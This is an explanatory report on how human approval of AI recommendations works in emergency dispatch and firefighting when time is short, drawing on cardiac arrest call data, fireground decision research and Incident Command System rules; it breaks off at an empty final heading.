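# Human approval of AI recommendations in emergency response when time is short

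## What is an approval gate, and how much time does an emergency leave for one?

Ambulance, fire and police services, and the call centres that send them out, increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) that recommends an action for a person to approve, such as sending an ambulance, passing a caller on to a non-urgent line or ordering a district to evacuate. An approval gate is the point at which such an action waits until a named person accepts or refuses it. In a call centre that person is usually a dispatcher, used here to mean anyone who takes emergency calls or decides what help to send. The gate is meant to keep a person in charge of what happens next, and whether it does depends a good deal on how much time that person has.

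Suppose a woman in the US calls 911 because her husband has collapsed. Software analyses the call and, a minute in, displays an alert telling the dispatcher that this is a probable cardiac arrest and to start CPR instructions. In a cardiac arrest, the heart suddenly stops pumping. CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) keeps some blood moving by compressing the chest, and a dispatcher can talk an untrained caller through it. Alerts roughly like this exist. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026), and Copenhagen's dispatch centre has tried out a cardiac arrest alert.

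Several things now have to happen in order. The dispatcher has to notice the line while listening to a frightened caller and typing an address. She has to understand what it recommends. Then she has to judge it against what she has heard, perhaps asking one more question ("Is he breathing normally?") and waiting for the answer. An expert often judges by recognising the type of situation and taking the first workable action it suggests, without comparing options. Psychologists call this a recognition-primed decision. She then accepts or refuses the recommendation. Last, someone has to carry out the action. Here it is the caller, who must put the phone down, get her husband flat on the floor and start pressing.

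A gate is possible only if all of this fits into the time available:

notice + understand + judge + respond + carry out ≤ time budget

The time budget runs from when the recommendation appears until acting on it would no longer help. Of the five terms on the left, only judging makes approval a decision, and the time available for it is whatever remains after the other four.

### Working the sum for a cardiac arrest

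Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 10 percent for every minute without CPR. *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* gives a range of 7 to 10 percent. Because there is no single moment at which help becomes useless, dispatch centres work to a target. The minimum acceptable standard in the American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* is a median of under 90 seconds from receiving the call to recognising the arrest, and under 150 seconds to the first compression.

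If the alert appears 60 seconds into the call, the dispatcher has 30 seconds left to notice, understand, judge and respond. That is enough for a question and an answer when the line is clear and the caller is calm, but many calls don't meet those conditions. Farquharson and colleagues listened to a random sample of 200 recorded calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service from 2019 and 2020 in which dispatchers gave CPR instructions. They found communication trouble, such as a distorted line, in 48 percent of the calls and strong emotion in about 45 percent.

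In the same recordings, the final step, from the caller confirming that the patient was unconscious and not breathing normally to the first compression, took a median of 151 seconds, and the middle half of calls ranged from 108 to 223 seconds. The American standard allows about as long as that median for the entire call. Getting the patient flat took a median of 40 seconds after the dispatcher asked, but 136 seconds when the caller worried that the patient was too heavy, and more than 11 minutes in the worst case. Starting compressions took another 50 seconds from the instruction.

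So in a typical Scottish call, a dispatcher who approved the alert instantly would still have missed the 150-second mark. Most of the delay happens at the scene, where the dispatcher cannot see, so approving the alert faster would barely reduce it. But there is also no time to spare. If survival falls in a straight line between the estimates, a 15-second check takes away around 2 percent of the patient's chance of survival, and the check has to make up for that loss by catching mistakes.

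The sum above assumes that each step waits for the one before, but only actions that depend on the approval have to wait for it. A well-run call centre runs the other steps in parallel where it can. The American Heart Association recommends sending the ambulance once a caller says the patient is not conscious or not breathing normally, while the dispatcher is still working out whether this is a cardiac arrest. In the Farquharson and colleagues sample, dispatchers had the location and phone number they needed to send an ambulance after a median of 36 seconds.

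### Time bands

Emergency decisions differ in their budgets by a factor of a thousand or more, and it helps to sort them roughly.

| Time budget | Example | What uses up the time | What a person can do at a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Braking trains close to an earthquake's epicentre | The shaking arrives | React, at most |
| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Starting CPR instructions: 90 seconds from an alert one minute into the call to the American Heart Association's limit for the first compression | Survival falls with each minute | Check one or two facts |
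| 2 to 30 minutes | Pulling crews out of a burning building that may collapse | The structure weakens | Look at a second source, ask a colleague |
| Hours | Evacuating a coast before a hurricane | Roads need time to empty before the wind rises | Question the forecast, ask for another model run, consult |

Only the cardiac arrest figure is based on a published standard. The other three placements are approximate, and one kind of event can fall into several bands. A wildfire may leave hours when it is in the next valley but only minutes when it is at the end of the street. In the collapsing building, the incident commander makes the decision. This is the person with overall authority under the Incident Command System, the standard American way of organising an emergency response.

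When an emergency leaves less than 10 seconds, there is rarely time for an approval gate, because reading a line and pressing a key use up much of that time and carrying out the action needs the rest. People can still decide, but they have to do it earlier or differently. A railway can grant pre-approval, which is authority given in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. The observable condition that puts the action into effect is called the trigger point. For the railway, it is a forecast of shaking above some level; in other emergencies, it might be a fire crossing a ridge. Another arrangement is the veto window, a short period in which a person can stop an action. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead, whereas at an approval gate nothing would be done.

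### How a gate fails

A person at an approval gate can accept a wrong recommendation (a false approval), reject a right one (a false refusal), or give the right answer too late for it to help. A log can show that an answer came too late only if it includes timestamps as well as "accepted" or "refused".

The harm from a wrong approval or a wrong refusal depends on the action, which matters for the design of a gate. If the dispatcher in the example wrongly approves, an adult whose heart is beating gets chest compressions. The American Heart Association cites research in which about 1 in 50 such patients had a chest wall injury and none had an internal organ injury. If she wrongly refuses, a person in cardiac arrest goes without CPR until somebody else spots the mistake or the crew arrives. The second error is much worse, so she should accept when in doubt, and a long check is hard to justify.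 If the software instead recommends passing a caller with stomach pain to a non-urgent line, a wrong approval can kill, while a wrong refusal takes up a few minutes of a dispatcher's time, so the same 15 seconds of checking would be much more useful on this call.

How often the person faces a wrong recommendation depends on the detector behind it, which can be described by its sensitivity and its positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches. It can also be measured for people. In the studies cited by *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle*, dispatchers recognised between 46 and 98 percent of cardiac arrests, and the American Heart Association's goal is 75 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of the detector's alerts that are true. The two measures can differ widely when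 the event is rare.

Scotland's ambulance service receives around 700,000 emergency calls a year, and its crews attempt resuscitation after a cardiac arrest for around 3,100 people, or roughly one for every 225 calls. A hypothetical detector that caught 90 percent of those arrests (its sensitivity) and raised a false alert on 1 percent of all other calls would produce about 2,790 true alerts and 6,970 false ones. Its positive predictive value would be 29 percent, so a dispatcher who accepted every alert would be wrong about seven times in ten. Cutting the false alerts to one in every thousand of those other calls would raise the positive predictive value to 80 percent. A vendor who quotes only the sensitivity leaves out how many of the alerts a dispatcher receives will be false. Staff who receive many alarms that need no action tend to respond to them more slowly or miss them, which is known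 as alarm fatigue.

The opposite habit is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of it, instead of checking for oneself. Reliance on the absence of advice is easier to overlook. A dispatcher who has come to rely on the cardiac arrest alert may stop asking about breathing when no alert appears, and so miss the arrests that the software misses. An approval gate does not operate in that case, because there is no recommendation to approve.

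Approval is a rubber stamp when a person is about as likely to approve a wrong recommendation as a right one. Removing that person would change only the speed of the response. Lawyers and philosophers instead want "meaningful human control", which requires that a person's reasons shape what a machine does and that someone can answer for the result.

### Where emergency services use AI at the end of 2026

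The most recent count comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which Carey calls *State of AI in Public Safety* in a version written for the trade site EMS1. In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reported in early December 2026 that 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The respondents said AI should start with routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

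The survey is very probably the work of APCO International, the professional association for emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, a company that sells software, including AI, to 911 centres. That same week, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) credited the two organisations with research that had identified the same three priorities. The word "exploring" may explain the gap between 42 percent and two-thirds, since it can include centres that have only read about AI products. Both figures warrant caution because RapidSOS has products to sell, and because a survey of 740 individuals, some of whom may share an employer, does not directly measure the share of centres using AI.

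Most of the uses that the respondents favour only provide information. Transcription shows the caller's words on screen, and translation puts them into English. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview by the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, also lists noise reduction, gunshot detectors and wildfire sensors that notify dispatchers and can send them thermal images. It describes software at a centre in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that alerts supervisors when it detects certain keywords in a call. Evacuation models also belong in this group if they only estimate how long an area takes to empty along its roads.

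An AI system makes a recommendation when its output names an action. A wildfire sensor that reports smoke is only providing information, unless it also proposes an action such as sending two engines. Triage prompts are recommendations because they suggest the call's priority or the next instruction to read out. An evacuation model also makes a recommendation when it advises clearing a particular zone now. A product's label does not always show whether its output is information or a recommendation. Motorola Solutions (2026) advertises AI agents that supply first responders with real-time translation, which is information, and with "pre-dispatch intelligence", which could be either.

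With non-emergency calls, by contrast, the software often acts by itself. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that have handed such calls to AI, and Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is phasing in a multilingual system for them, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a paper by the US telecommunications agency based on a symposium, site visits and 14 interviews, credits AI with cutting non-emergency calls by up to 40 percent at the centre in Jefferson County, Colorado, and by 36 percent on average in Monterey County, California. These figures measure relief for staff and don't show how many of those callers needed a person.

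In some of these systems, nobody approves the handling of individual calls. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* describes call diversion that sends weather questions and damage reports to another department during a storm "without requiring manual intervention". This is effectively pre-approval, because a manager decided beforehand which kinds of calls may be diverted, and the software identifies them.

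Tools that only inform have no gate either, and their errors can still affect the patient's care. If a translation turns "he isn't breathing" into "he is breathing hard", the dispatcher has nothing to accept or refuse, and she will judge any recommendation later in the call against the mistranslation.

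## How do experienced commanders decide under time pressure?

A person at an approval gate can take a second or an hour to judge a recommendation, depending on how they decide. Fire commanders give orders in seconds. While a roof is burning through, they have no time for the classical method, in which a person lists the options, scores each on everything that matters and picks the one with the highest total. In 1985 the US Army, which wanted decision aids for its own commanders, paid a small firm of psychologists in Ohio to find out how fire commanders decide so quickly.

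### The fireground interviews

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers who had at least 12 years' experience and an average of 23. The interviewers asked for incidents that were unusual or had tested the officer as a commander, and collected 32, nearly all fires. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewer then put the events on a timeline and, for each point where the officer could have acted differently, asked what he had seen, which options he had considered and how he had chosen.

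The researchers had predicted that commanders would compare only two options because there would be no time for more. They thought this was a radical idea, but it was too cautious, as the officers kept saying that they had not made a decision at all. To establish that a choice had existed, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves, such as something foolish a novice might try. Counted this way, the incidents contained 156 decision points. One fire, at an oil pumping station, is shown in a separate column here because it went so differently from the rest.

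| How the commander arrived at the action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical situation and its typical action | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Had to invent an option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The commanders recognised a single typical action in 81 percent of cases and compared options in fewer than 12 percent. They settled on the action in under a minute in 78 percent of cases. When they did compare options, they did so briefly. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and could use either the remains of the staircase or a hand ladder. He chose the ladder because it was safer and made no further comparison.

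The pumping station fire burned for a week among tanks of oil and gas, and the local crews had never seen anything like it. Their commanders argued over every move and stopped fighting the fire on the third day to plan. One of them said, "Our heads were like stone." Consultants brought in later had fought fires of that size before and immediately saw what to do. The local commanders relied on recognition at 45 percent of their decision points, compared with 87 percent in the other incidents.

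### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. The steps below follow the later version in *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* by ShadowBox Training, a company that sells training based on Klein's work. The examples come from the original interviews.

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, and matches them to a type of incident. The type is a blend of many past fires, and officers seldom recalled a particular one.
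2. The match brings expectations. If water is reaching the seat of a fire, for instance, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds.
3. It also suggests which goals are realistic, such as putting the fire out or only getting people away from it.
4. A typical action comes to mind, sometimes with a second one in reserve.
5. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular place. He goes ahead if it works, alters it if it nearly works, and otherwise turns to the next action.

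When an expectation fails, he goes back to the first step and reassesses the situation.

One commander in the study was called to a suspected fire in the basement of an apartment building. On the way he guessed that it was burning rubbish, and he saw no smoke as he walked past the front. In the basement he found flames filling the laundry chute and climbing past the ceiling. He knew this type of fire, in which a shaft carries flames up through the building, and that the typical response is to spray water on it from above. He expected to be able to contain the fire and aimed to put it out. He sent a hose to the second floor and did not think of evacuating the building.

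Then he found that the fire had already passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from the front eaves. This did not fit a fire he could contain. He worked out that it must have gone up the chute to the fourth floor, against the ceiling there and along the hall towards the front of the building. His goal changed to search and rescue, and he called a second alarm to get enough people to search the fourth floor and keep the front stairway clear.

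*Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) presents three versions of the model, from simplest to fullest. In the first, the commander recognizes the situation and acts immediately, as with the hose. In the second, he checks the action in his mind before taking it. In the third, he checks several actions, one at a time, until one passes.

A rescue in the 1988 study shows the last of these. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first considered the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but he imagined turning her over to fit it and realized that this would endanger her and the crew. The standard strap had the same flaw, and he couldn't find a way to adapt it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered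 that the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders buckle from behind. He thought of this less than a minute after he arrived.

The belt was a poor choice because it was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The woman slipped through it and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Someone who takes the first action that seems workable can miss a better one, and here an outside suggestion would have been welcome.

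### Watching commanders at work

Interviews about past fires depend on memory, and four of the incidents in the 1988 study were more than five years old. For the wildland study, two observers lived for eight days among the teams fighting a group of forest fires that burned more than 25,000 acres. Taynor and colleagues covered 110 decision points in interviews with 17 commanders and section heads, who had a median of 24 years in firefighting. Some interviews took place during the fires and others three or five months later.

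Recognition was less common in this study. People recognised both the situation and the action to take, without comparing alternatives, in 51 percent of cases, and compared possible actions side by side in 45 percent. Part of the drop comes from a stricter coding rule. The earlier study would have counted as recognition the cases in which someone weighed rival explanations of the situation and then acted without comparing options, but the new one excluded them. There were only five such cases, and including them would raise the figure to about 55 percent. The wildland teams also had more time. Their median decision time was somewhere between five minutes and an hour, though nearly a third of their decisions took less than 30 seconds. Many of the decisions were also about people and organisations, such as how to divide the fires among teams. The teams compared options in 61 percent of these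 decisions, against 38 percent of those within their own specialty.

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) filmed British incident commanders at real emergencies, coded the footage independently, and used it to prompt the commanders' recollections. The commanders departed markedly from the step-by-step models behind the official guidance. Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services*, which describes the work of the university's own researchers, reports that the helmet-camera footage showed commanders relying on instinct and on experience of similar incidents. Commanders often gather information and then act without forming an explicit plan in between, according to Cohen-Hatton and Honey's *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*.

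That second study was an attempt to restore the missing step. According to the trade site Wildfire Today, 48 incident commanders from 11 UK services had an hour of training. Some learned to use "decision controls", a quick mental checklist of the goal, the expected consequences and whether the benefit justifies the risk. The researchers compared them with conventionally trained commanders in a virtual house fire, in live burns of buildings due for demolition and on a mock fireground. Cardiff University reports that the commanders who used the checklist planned more explicitly, relied less on instinct and had a better grasp of the situation.

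This suggests that commanders can learn to fit a short check into a fast decision, which is encouraging for anyone designing a gate. But the reported gains are in how the commanders thought and communicated, and we can't tell from them whether fewer people would have been hurt.

### When recognition can be trusted

The evidence that commanders under time pressure mostly don't compare options is fairly solid. The finding went against the first researchers' own prediction, and the camera study, by a different group in another country, supports it. The 81 percent figure is much less reliable. Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, and they presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm proof of the model. The wildland study did check coder agreement, on 18 decision points, and the coders agreed on 94 percent of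 the actions and 89 percent of the situations. The percentage also depends on what counts as a decision point. Many decision points in the 1988 study were routine moments within a difficult fire, and including more of them would raise the figure.

The 1988 study examined how commanders decided but did not score whether they were right. This matters for an approval gate because a commander can recognise a situation within seconds and still be wrong about it.

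Commanders sometimes notice signs that they have misread a fire. One officer in the study led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, but the water had too little effect. The house was growing very hot and was oddly quiet. He didn't know why, and ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. The researchers think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do. If so, an expert can be right to stop before he can say what is wrong, and an approval step that requires a reason for every refusal could use up the minute he needs to act.

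In other cases, commanders notice nothing unusual until it is too late. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 2013 explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. Firefighters attacked the fire as they would any other building fire, and several were killed when ammonium nitrate stored at the site detonated. Kern and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the crews knew how much of it was there, but in either version the fire looked familiar and the crews did not foresee the explosion. New hazards such as lithium-ion batteries create more scenes of this kind. Stress can make matters worse. *Emergency management decision-making in a changing world* (Butler, Flin and colleagues, 2024), a review of 70 papers, cites simulations in which stress distorted which information fire commanders accepted.

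Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had spent his on its successes, worked together for several years to establish when it deserves trust. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, require two things:

- The environment must offer valid cues, which means that there are stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next.
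- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building is likely to give some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many buildings burn. Share prices don't meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted them would already be reflected in the price. A fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports doesn't meet the second, because firefighters have had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves.

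A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is skilled, since a mistaken intuition can feel just like a skilled one. A job title isn't much better, because most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A dispatcher may be very good at hearing whether a patient is breathing normally but poor at telling which callers can safely wait, if she never learns what happened to the callers she sent to the non-urgent line. An official who orders one evacuation in ten years has had little practice. Kahneman and Klein discuss neither job, so both examples are inferences from their conditions for skilled intuition.

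Kahneman and Klein also identify two situations where algorithms do clearly better than people. In the first, the cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently. In the second, the cues are so reliable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. A person's intuition is unlikely to add much to a recommendation in either case, but Kahneman and Klein still want people to supervise the algorithm and watch for changed conditions.

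### Checking with and without a picture of the scene

At an approval gate, the proposed action comes from software instead of the commander's own memory. Neither of the fireground studies tested this. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions in which a commander chose from options supplied by someone else, and found none among the 156. Their work's implications for approval gates therefore have to be inferred from related cases.

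The closest example comes from the wildland study. During a burst of heavy radio traffic, a commander heard one of his people describe the fire's behaviour. He knew where that person and the fire were, so he recognised at once, without investigating, that the description had to be wrong. The overpass rescue also suggests that such checks can be fast, since the commander considered several pieces of equipment in under a minute. If commanders can test a colleague's report or their own ideas this quickly, they can probably do the same with a machine's recommendation, though this is a modest inference rather than a finding from either case.

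Klein and colleagues' decision times apply only to someone who already understands the situation. The researchers acknowledged that these times cover choosing an action but not working out what was going on, which was often the more important part. A commander who has been at a fire for ten minutes has done that work before the recommendation appears, but someone who starts when it appears has to fit the work into the time available, along with everything else.

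Suppose a supervisor in a call centre takes over a call halfway through. Her screen shows a summary written by the software and, below it, a recommendation to send the caller to a non-urgent line. She can check whether the recommendation follows from the summary, and it probably will, because the same system produced both. But if the summary leaves out the caller's chest pain, she can't discover that from the screen. She may still feel confident. As Kahneman and Klein explain, people's confidence often depends much more on how consistent the information is than on how good it is.

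The supervisor could still decide whether to trust the system in general, as commanders do with people. In one of the fires in the 1988 study, crews told their commander that a burning apartment was too dangerous and that they were pulling out. He accepted this without going to look because he was confident that they would have stayed if they could. A record of how often the software is right could give the supervisor similar grounds for trust, but it would not help her pick out the wrong recommendations. If right and wrong recommendations look the same to her, she will approve both equally often, and her approval is a rubber stamp however conscientious she is. That follows from the definition, but finding out how often people in real centres are in her position requires evidence that the fireground studies cannot provide.

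A person can form a picture of an emergency without being at the scene. In the wildland study, 88 percent of the decision points depended on something that other people had told the commander. To check a recommendation, the person needs a picture that comes from somewhere other than the software that made it. A dispatcher who has listened to the caller for a minute has one, even if it is incomplete. Some designs ask for the person's own judgement before showing the recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it.

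A commander's picture of the situation can also be wrong, which leads to the rejection of correct information. At a factory fire in the 1988 study, the commander thought he was dealing with a small building because he couldn't see a much larger wing behind it. A captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand at the back. The captain, who was not used to working with this commander, felt that the commander wasn't taking the report seriously. He had to climb down and repeat it face to face before the commander would reconsider. Commanders may also dismiss warnings from software that has data on what is behind the building, and software can't follow up in person.

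Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would either ignore aids that supplied options or perform worse with them, and would do better with aids that improved their grasp of the situation. They did not test this hypothesis, but the laundry chute fire shows why it is plausible. If a screen had displayed a recommendation to evacuate while the commander was in the basement, he would probably have rejected it, since he thought he could contain the fire. An alert about smoke on the fourth floor would have given him the fact that later changed his mind.

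## Who approves what under the Incident Command System?

Under the Incident Command System, officials decide in advance who will be in charge and how much authority that person will have. Most urgent orders then go out without anyone else's approval. For example, a superior rarely approves the order of a fire commander who knows what to do within a minute.

The Incident Command System began in the 1970s, when agencies fighting fires in California wanted to work together better. According to *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), fire agencies adapted it for every type of incident in 1982, and the federal government built it into the National Incident Management System after a presidential directive in 2003. That framework covers everything from traffic accidents to major disasters, according to FEMA's *Course Introduction*.

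Approvals are easiest to follow in wildland fire, where two handbooks set them out. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026) gives the rules for federal fire agencies. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which writes shared standards for federal, state, tribal and local crews, publishes the *Incident Response Pocket Guide* (2025), a booklet that firefighters carry in the field.

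### From the first engine to the second morning

When a caller reports smoke in a national forest, the dispatcher doesn't have to ask anyone how many engines to send. The local fire chief has a preplanned dispatch plan, which serves as a pre-approval triggered by the report of a fire. It lists the number and type of crews and vehicles for each area, depending on the weather, the state of the vegetation and what is available. The chief's staff review the plan every year before the fire season.

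Under the federal standards, the first person on the scene who is qualified as an incident commander at any level, such as the captain of the first engine, takes command and keeps it until someone with the right qualification takes over. The agencies grade wildfires from type 5, the simplest, which two to six firefighters often contain within hours, up to type 1, and they grade commanders to match. If the fire becomes too complex for the captain's grade, she has to go on managing as much of it as she can until her replacement arrives. The rule is meant to ensure that no decision is delayed because the right commander is still on the way.

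By three o'clock the fire is bigger, and a higher-ranking commander arrives to replace her. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* requires that every transfer of command include a briefing on whatever the new commander needs to continue safely, and an announcement to everyone working on the incident. So the new commander should understand the situation by the time he becomes responsible for it.

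The incident commander has more crews than one person can direct, so he divides the fire into areas and puts someone in charge of each. FEMA recommends about five subordinates for each supervisor, but commanders can depart from this guideline. Everyone reports to only one supervisor, which protects them from conflicting orders.

At five the fire jumps a road and heads for some cabins. Now that the first attempt to put it out has failed, the agency administrator has to approve a strategy and a cost estimate. She is the official responsible for fires on that land, and she works away from the scene. She publishes both the strategy and the estimate in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System, a web-based system that also holds analyses of how the fire may behave.

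She also gives the commander a delegation of authority, which sets out the powers he may use and the objectives, priorities and constraints that come with them. The federal standards allow an oral delegation for fires of types 3 to 5. The US Wildland Fire Service, which the Interior Department created in January 2026, signs a delegation for every wildfire on the department's land.

Officials often ask how they can keep control when an incident occurs, and FEMA presents this delegation as the answer. It advises officials to set the policy and the limits, give them to a qualified commander, and then stay informed and make sure the commander acts responsibly. It does not tell officials to approve the commander's orders.

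Overnight, the commander's staff draft an incident action plan for the next operational period, the time one plan covers, often 12 or 24 hours. The plan typically contains the objectives, each section's assignment, the weather and fire forecasts, a map and a medical plan. The commander approves it, and the crews hear it at the morning briefing. There was no written plan on the first afternoon. FEMA wants every incident to have a plan but accepts that the response to a sudden incident may begin without a formal document. The pocket guide calls for a written plan in each operational period once a fire reaches type 3, while the federal standards say only that such a fire may require one.

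On the second day, a section supervisor has orders to keep the fire east of a creek. Nobody approves his individual moves. The pocket guide asks leaders to explain the task, its purpose and the intended result, and it counts acting without orders as good leadership. The federal standards say that a subordinate commander "must have the freedom to take decisive action" toward the objectives, because the person on the scene may understand the situation better than a distant senior commander.

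| Decision | Who approves it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which engines and crews go to a new fire | Local fire chief, in the preplanned dispatch plan | Before the season |
| Strategy and estimated cost | Agency administrator | After the first attack fails, and again if the fire passes a stated limit |
| The commander's powers | Agency administrator, through the delegation of authority | When a commander is to take charge |
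| Assignments for the next shift | Incident commander, in the incident action plan | Each operational period |
| How a crew carries out its assignment | Nobody above the crew's own supervisor | As the work goes on |
| Retreat when a fire reaches a trigger point | Nobody at that moment | Agreed before the crew starts work |

### What has to go back for approval

The administrator approves a strategy within limits, and the federal standards list what voids that approval. She must make a new decision if the fire leaves the planning area, becomes too complex for the people managing it, or passes the point where someone more senior has to approve. She must also make one if the strategy no longer works or costs look likely to exceed the estimate. Even if none of this happens, she has to reassess the fire at least every 14 days until it is out, unless she and the other approvers have recorded that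 the strategy has been met and set a date for reviewing it.

These limits work somewhat like trigger points, except that crossing one starts a review. They also reduce the number of decisions that need the administrator's attention. She might approve two or three strategies during a fire in which the crews make thousands of choices, so she can spend an hour on each strategy.

The rules do require approval for some individual actions. When national or regional fire activity reaches the third of five preparedness levels, Interior Department crews need a regional fire chief's express approval to carry out a prescribed burn, a fire lit on purpose to clear vegetation. A commander who wants to use equipment that the law normally bans from a wilderness area may need approval from the agency that manages the area. A prescribed burn can usually wait. Equipment in a wilderness is sometimes needed more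 urgently, but that approval protects the wilderness, and an official can agree on the procedure with the commander at the start.

Other risky acts require checks but not a superior's signature. Before a crew cuts a firebreak downhill towards a fire, its supervisor has to scout the route and keep in direct contact with a lookout who can see the flames. The people who make these checks will be on the slope themselves.

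### Acting and refusing without permission

Some messages and decisions are too urgent to go through the chain of command. A firefighter in trouble does not need permission to call "emergency traffic" over the radio, which tells everyone else to clear the channel. The pocket guide makes every firefighter responsible for warning others about hazards and tells crews to sound the alarm early.

Firefighters can also turn down an assignment that they believe is unsafe. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group gives four grounds:

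- the assignment violates safe work practices;
- conditions such as the weather make it unsafe;
- the person lacks the qualifications or experience;
- the equipment is defective.

The firefighter is expected to look for a safer way to do the job and to discuss it with the supervisor. If they can't agree, the firefighter turns the job down, and the supervisor immediately tells the safety officer or, if there isn't one, a more senior leader. The supervisor may still offer the job to another crew but must tell them that someone turned it down and why.

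A crew's refusal therefore keeps only that crew out of the operation, whereas a refusal at an approval gate would stop the action altogether. The rule ensures that the next crew hears the objection and can look at the slope themselves with a specific worry in mind. This is a better check than a second signature from someone who doesn't know about the first crew's doubts.

*How to Properly Refuse Risk* (2003) had already given the rule in nearly the same words. But people who have a right to refuse a risk may not feel free to use it. In an aviation safety alert, the Department of the Interior (2016) ordered staff to report any threat, even an implied one, to take away an assignment or act against a contract because someone had refused a risk. Presumably pilots had received such threats, or the department feared they would. An approval gate has the same weakness if dispatchers have to explain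 themselves to a manager when they reject the software's advice but not when they accept it.

A turn-down has to be based on an assessment of the risks. This is hard for someone who senses danger but can't yet say why, like the officer in the 1988 study who ordered his crew out of the burning house. He was in command, so he didn't need anyone's agreement. A junior firefighter with the same feeling would have had a harder time fitting it into the four grounds, although "conditions make it unsafe" is broad.

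### Trigger points and evacuation zones

Wildland crews use trigger points to decide when to leave. Before they start work, they must have communications, escape routes, safety zones, and lookouts who know the trigger points. If there is no place near a house where firefighters could survive the flames, the pocket guide allows them to prepare the house quickly if there is time, but they first set a trigger point for their retreat.

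Choosing the point takes some arithmetic. Suppose the slowest member of a crew needs 20 minutes to walk to safety and the supervisor wants 10 minutes to spare. A fire advancing at one mile an hour covers half a mile in those 30 minutes, so the crew should leave when the fire reaches a landmark half a mile away. When it does, the lookout reports it and everyone leaves, without anyone having to judge at that moment whether the danger is great enough to leave.

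The fire's speed is the least reliable figure in this calculation. The pocket guide warns that once a fire blows up (suddenly becomes far more intense), it usually overruns the crew's position in less than an hour and can do so in five minutes. A crew that needs 20 minutes to escape therefore has to leave at an earlier sign, such as a change in the wind. Acting on earlier signs will lead to more retreats that turn out to be unnecessary, so the crew gives up some work in exchange for safety.

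The National Wildfire Coordinating Group also uses "trigger point" for a condition that prompts people to reconsider their tactics rather than take a particular action. One example is wind lining up with the slope during the hottest part of the afternoon. The group also suggests a pause at around two o'clock, before the three hours in which fatal fires are especially common. Such trigger points are useful where people can foresee when they will need to think again but not what they should decide.

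Many emergency managers have divided their areas into evacuation zones. Florida's coastal counties publish lettered zones for hurricanes, and many counties in California have numbered ones for wildfires. The boundaries and names are set in advance, so an official can order "zone 4" to leave without drawing a map during the fire. Someone must still decide when people should leave. An incident commander usually recommends an evacuation, and an elected official or the sheriff orders it, depending on state law.

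Evacuation is therefore the main exception to the pattern, because an urgent act has to wait for another person's approval. Officials can remove the wait by agreeing in advance that, for example, zone 4 will leave if the fire crosses a certain ridge. Without such an agreement, the lookout's report only starts a round of calls, and the person with authority may be asleep or hard to reach. During the July 2025 flood in Kerr County, Texas, a firefighter's request for a public alert had to wait for a supervisor.

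### Does the system work as written?

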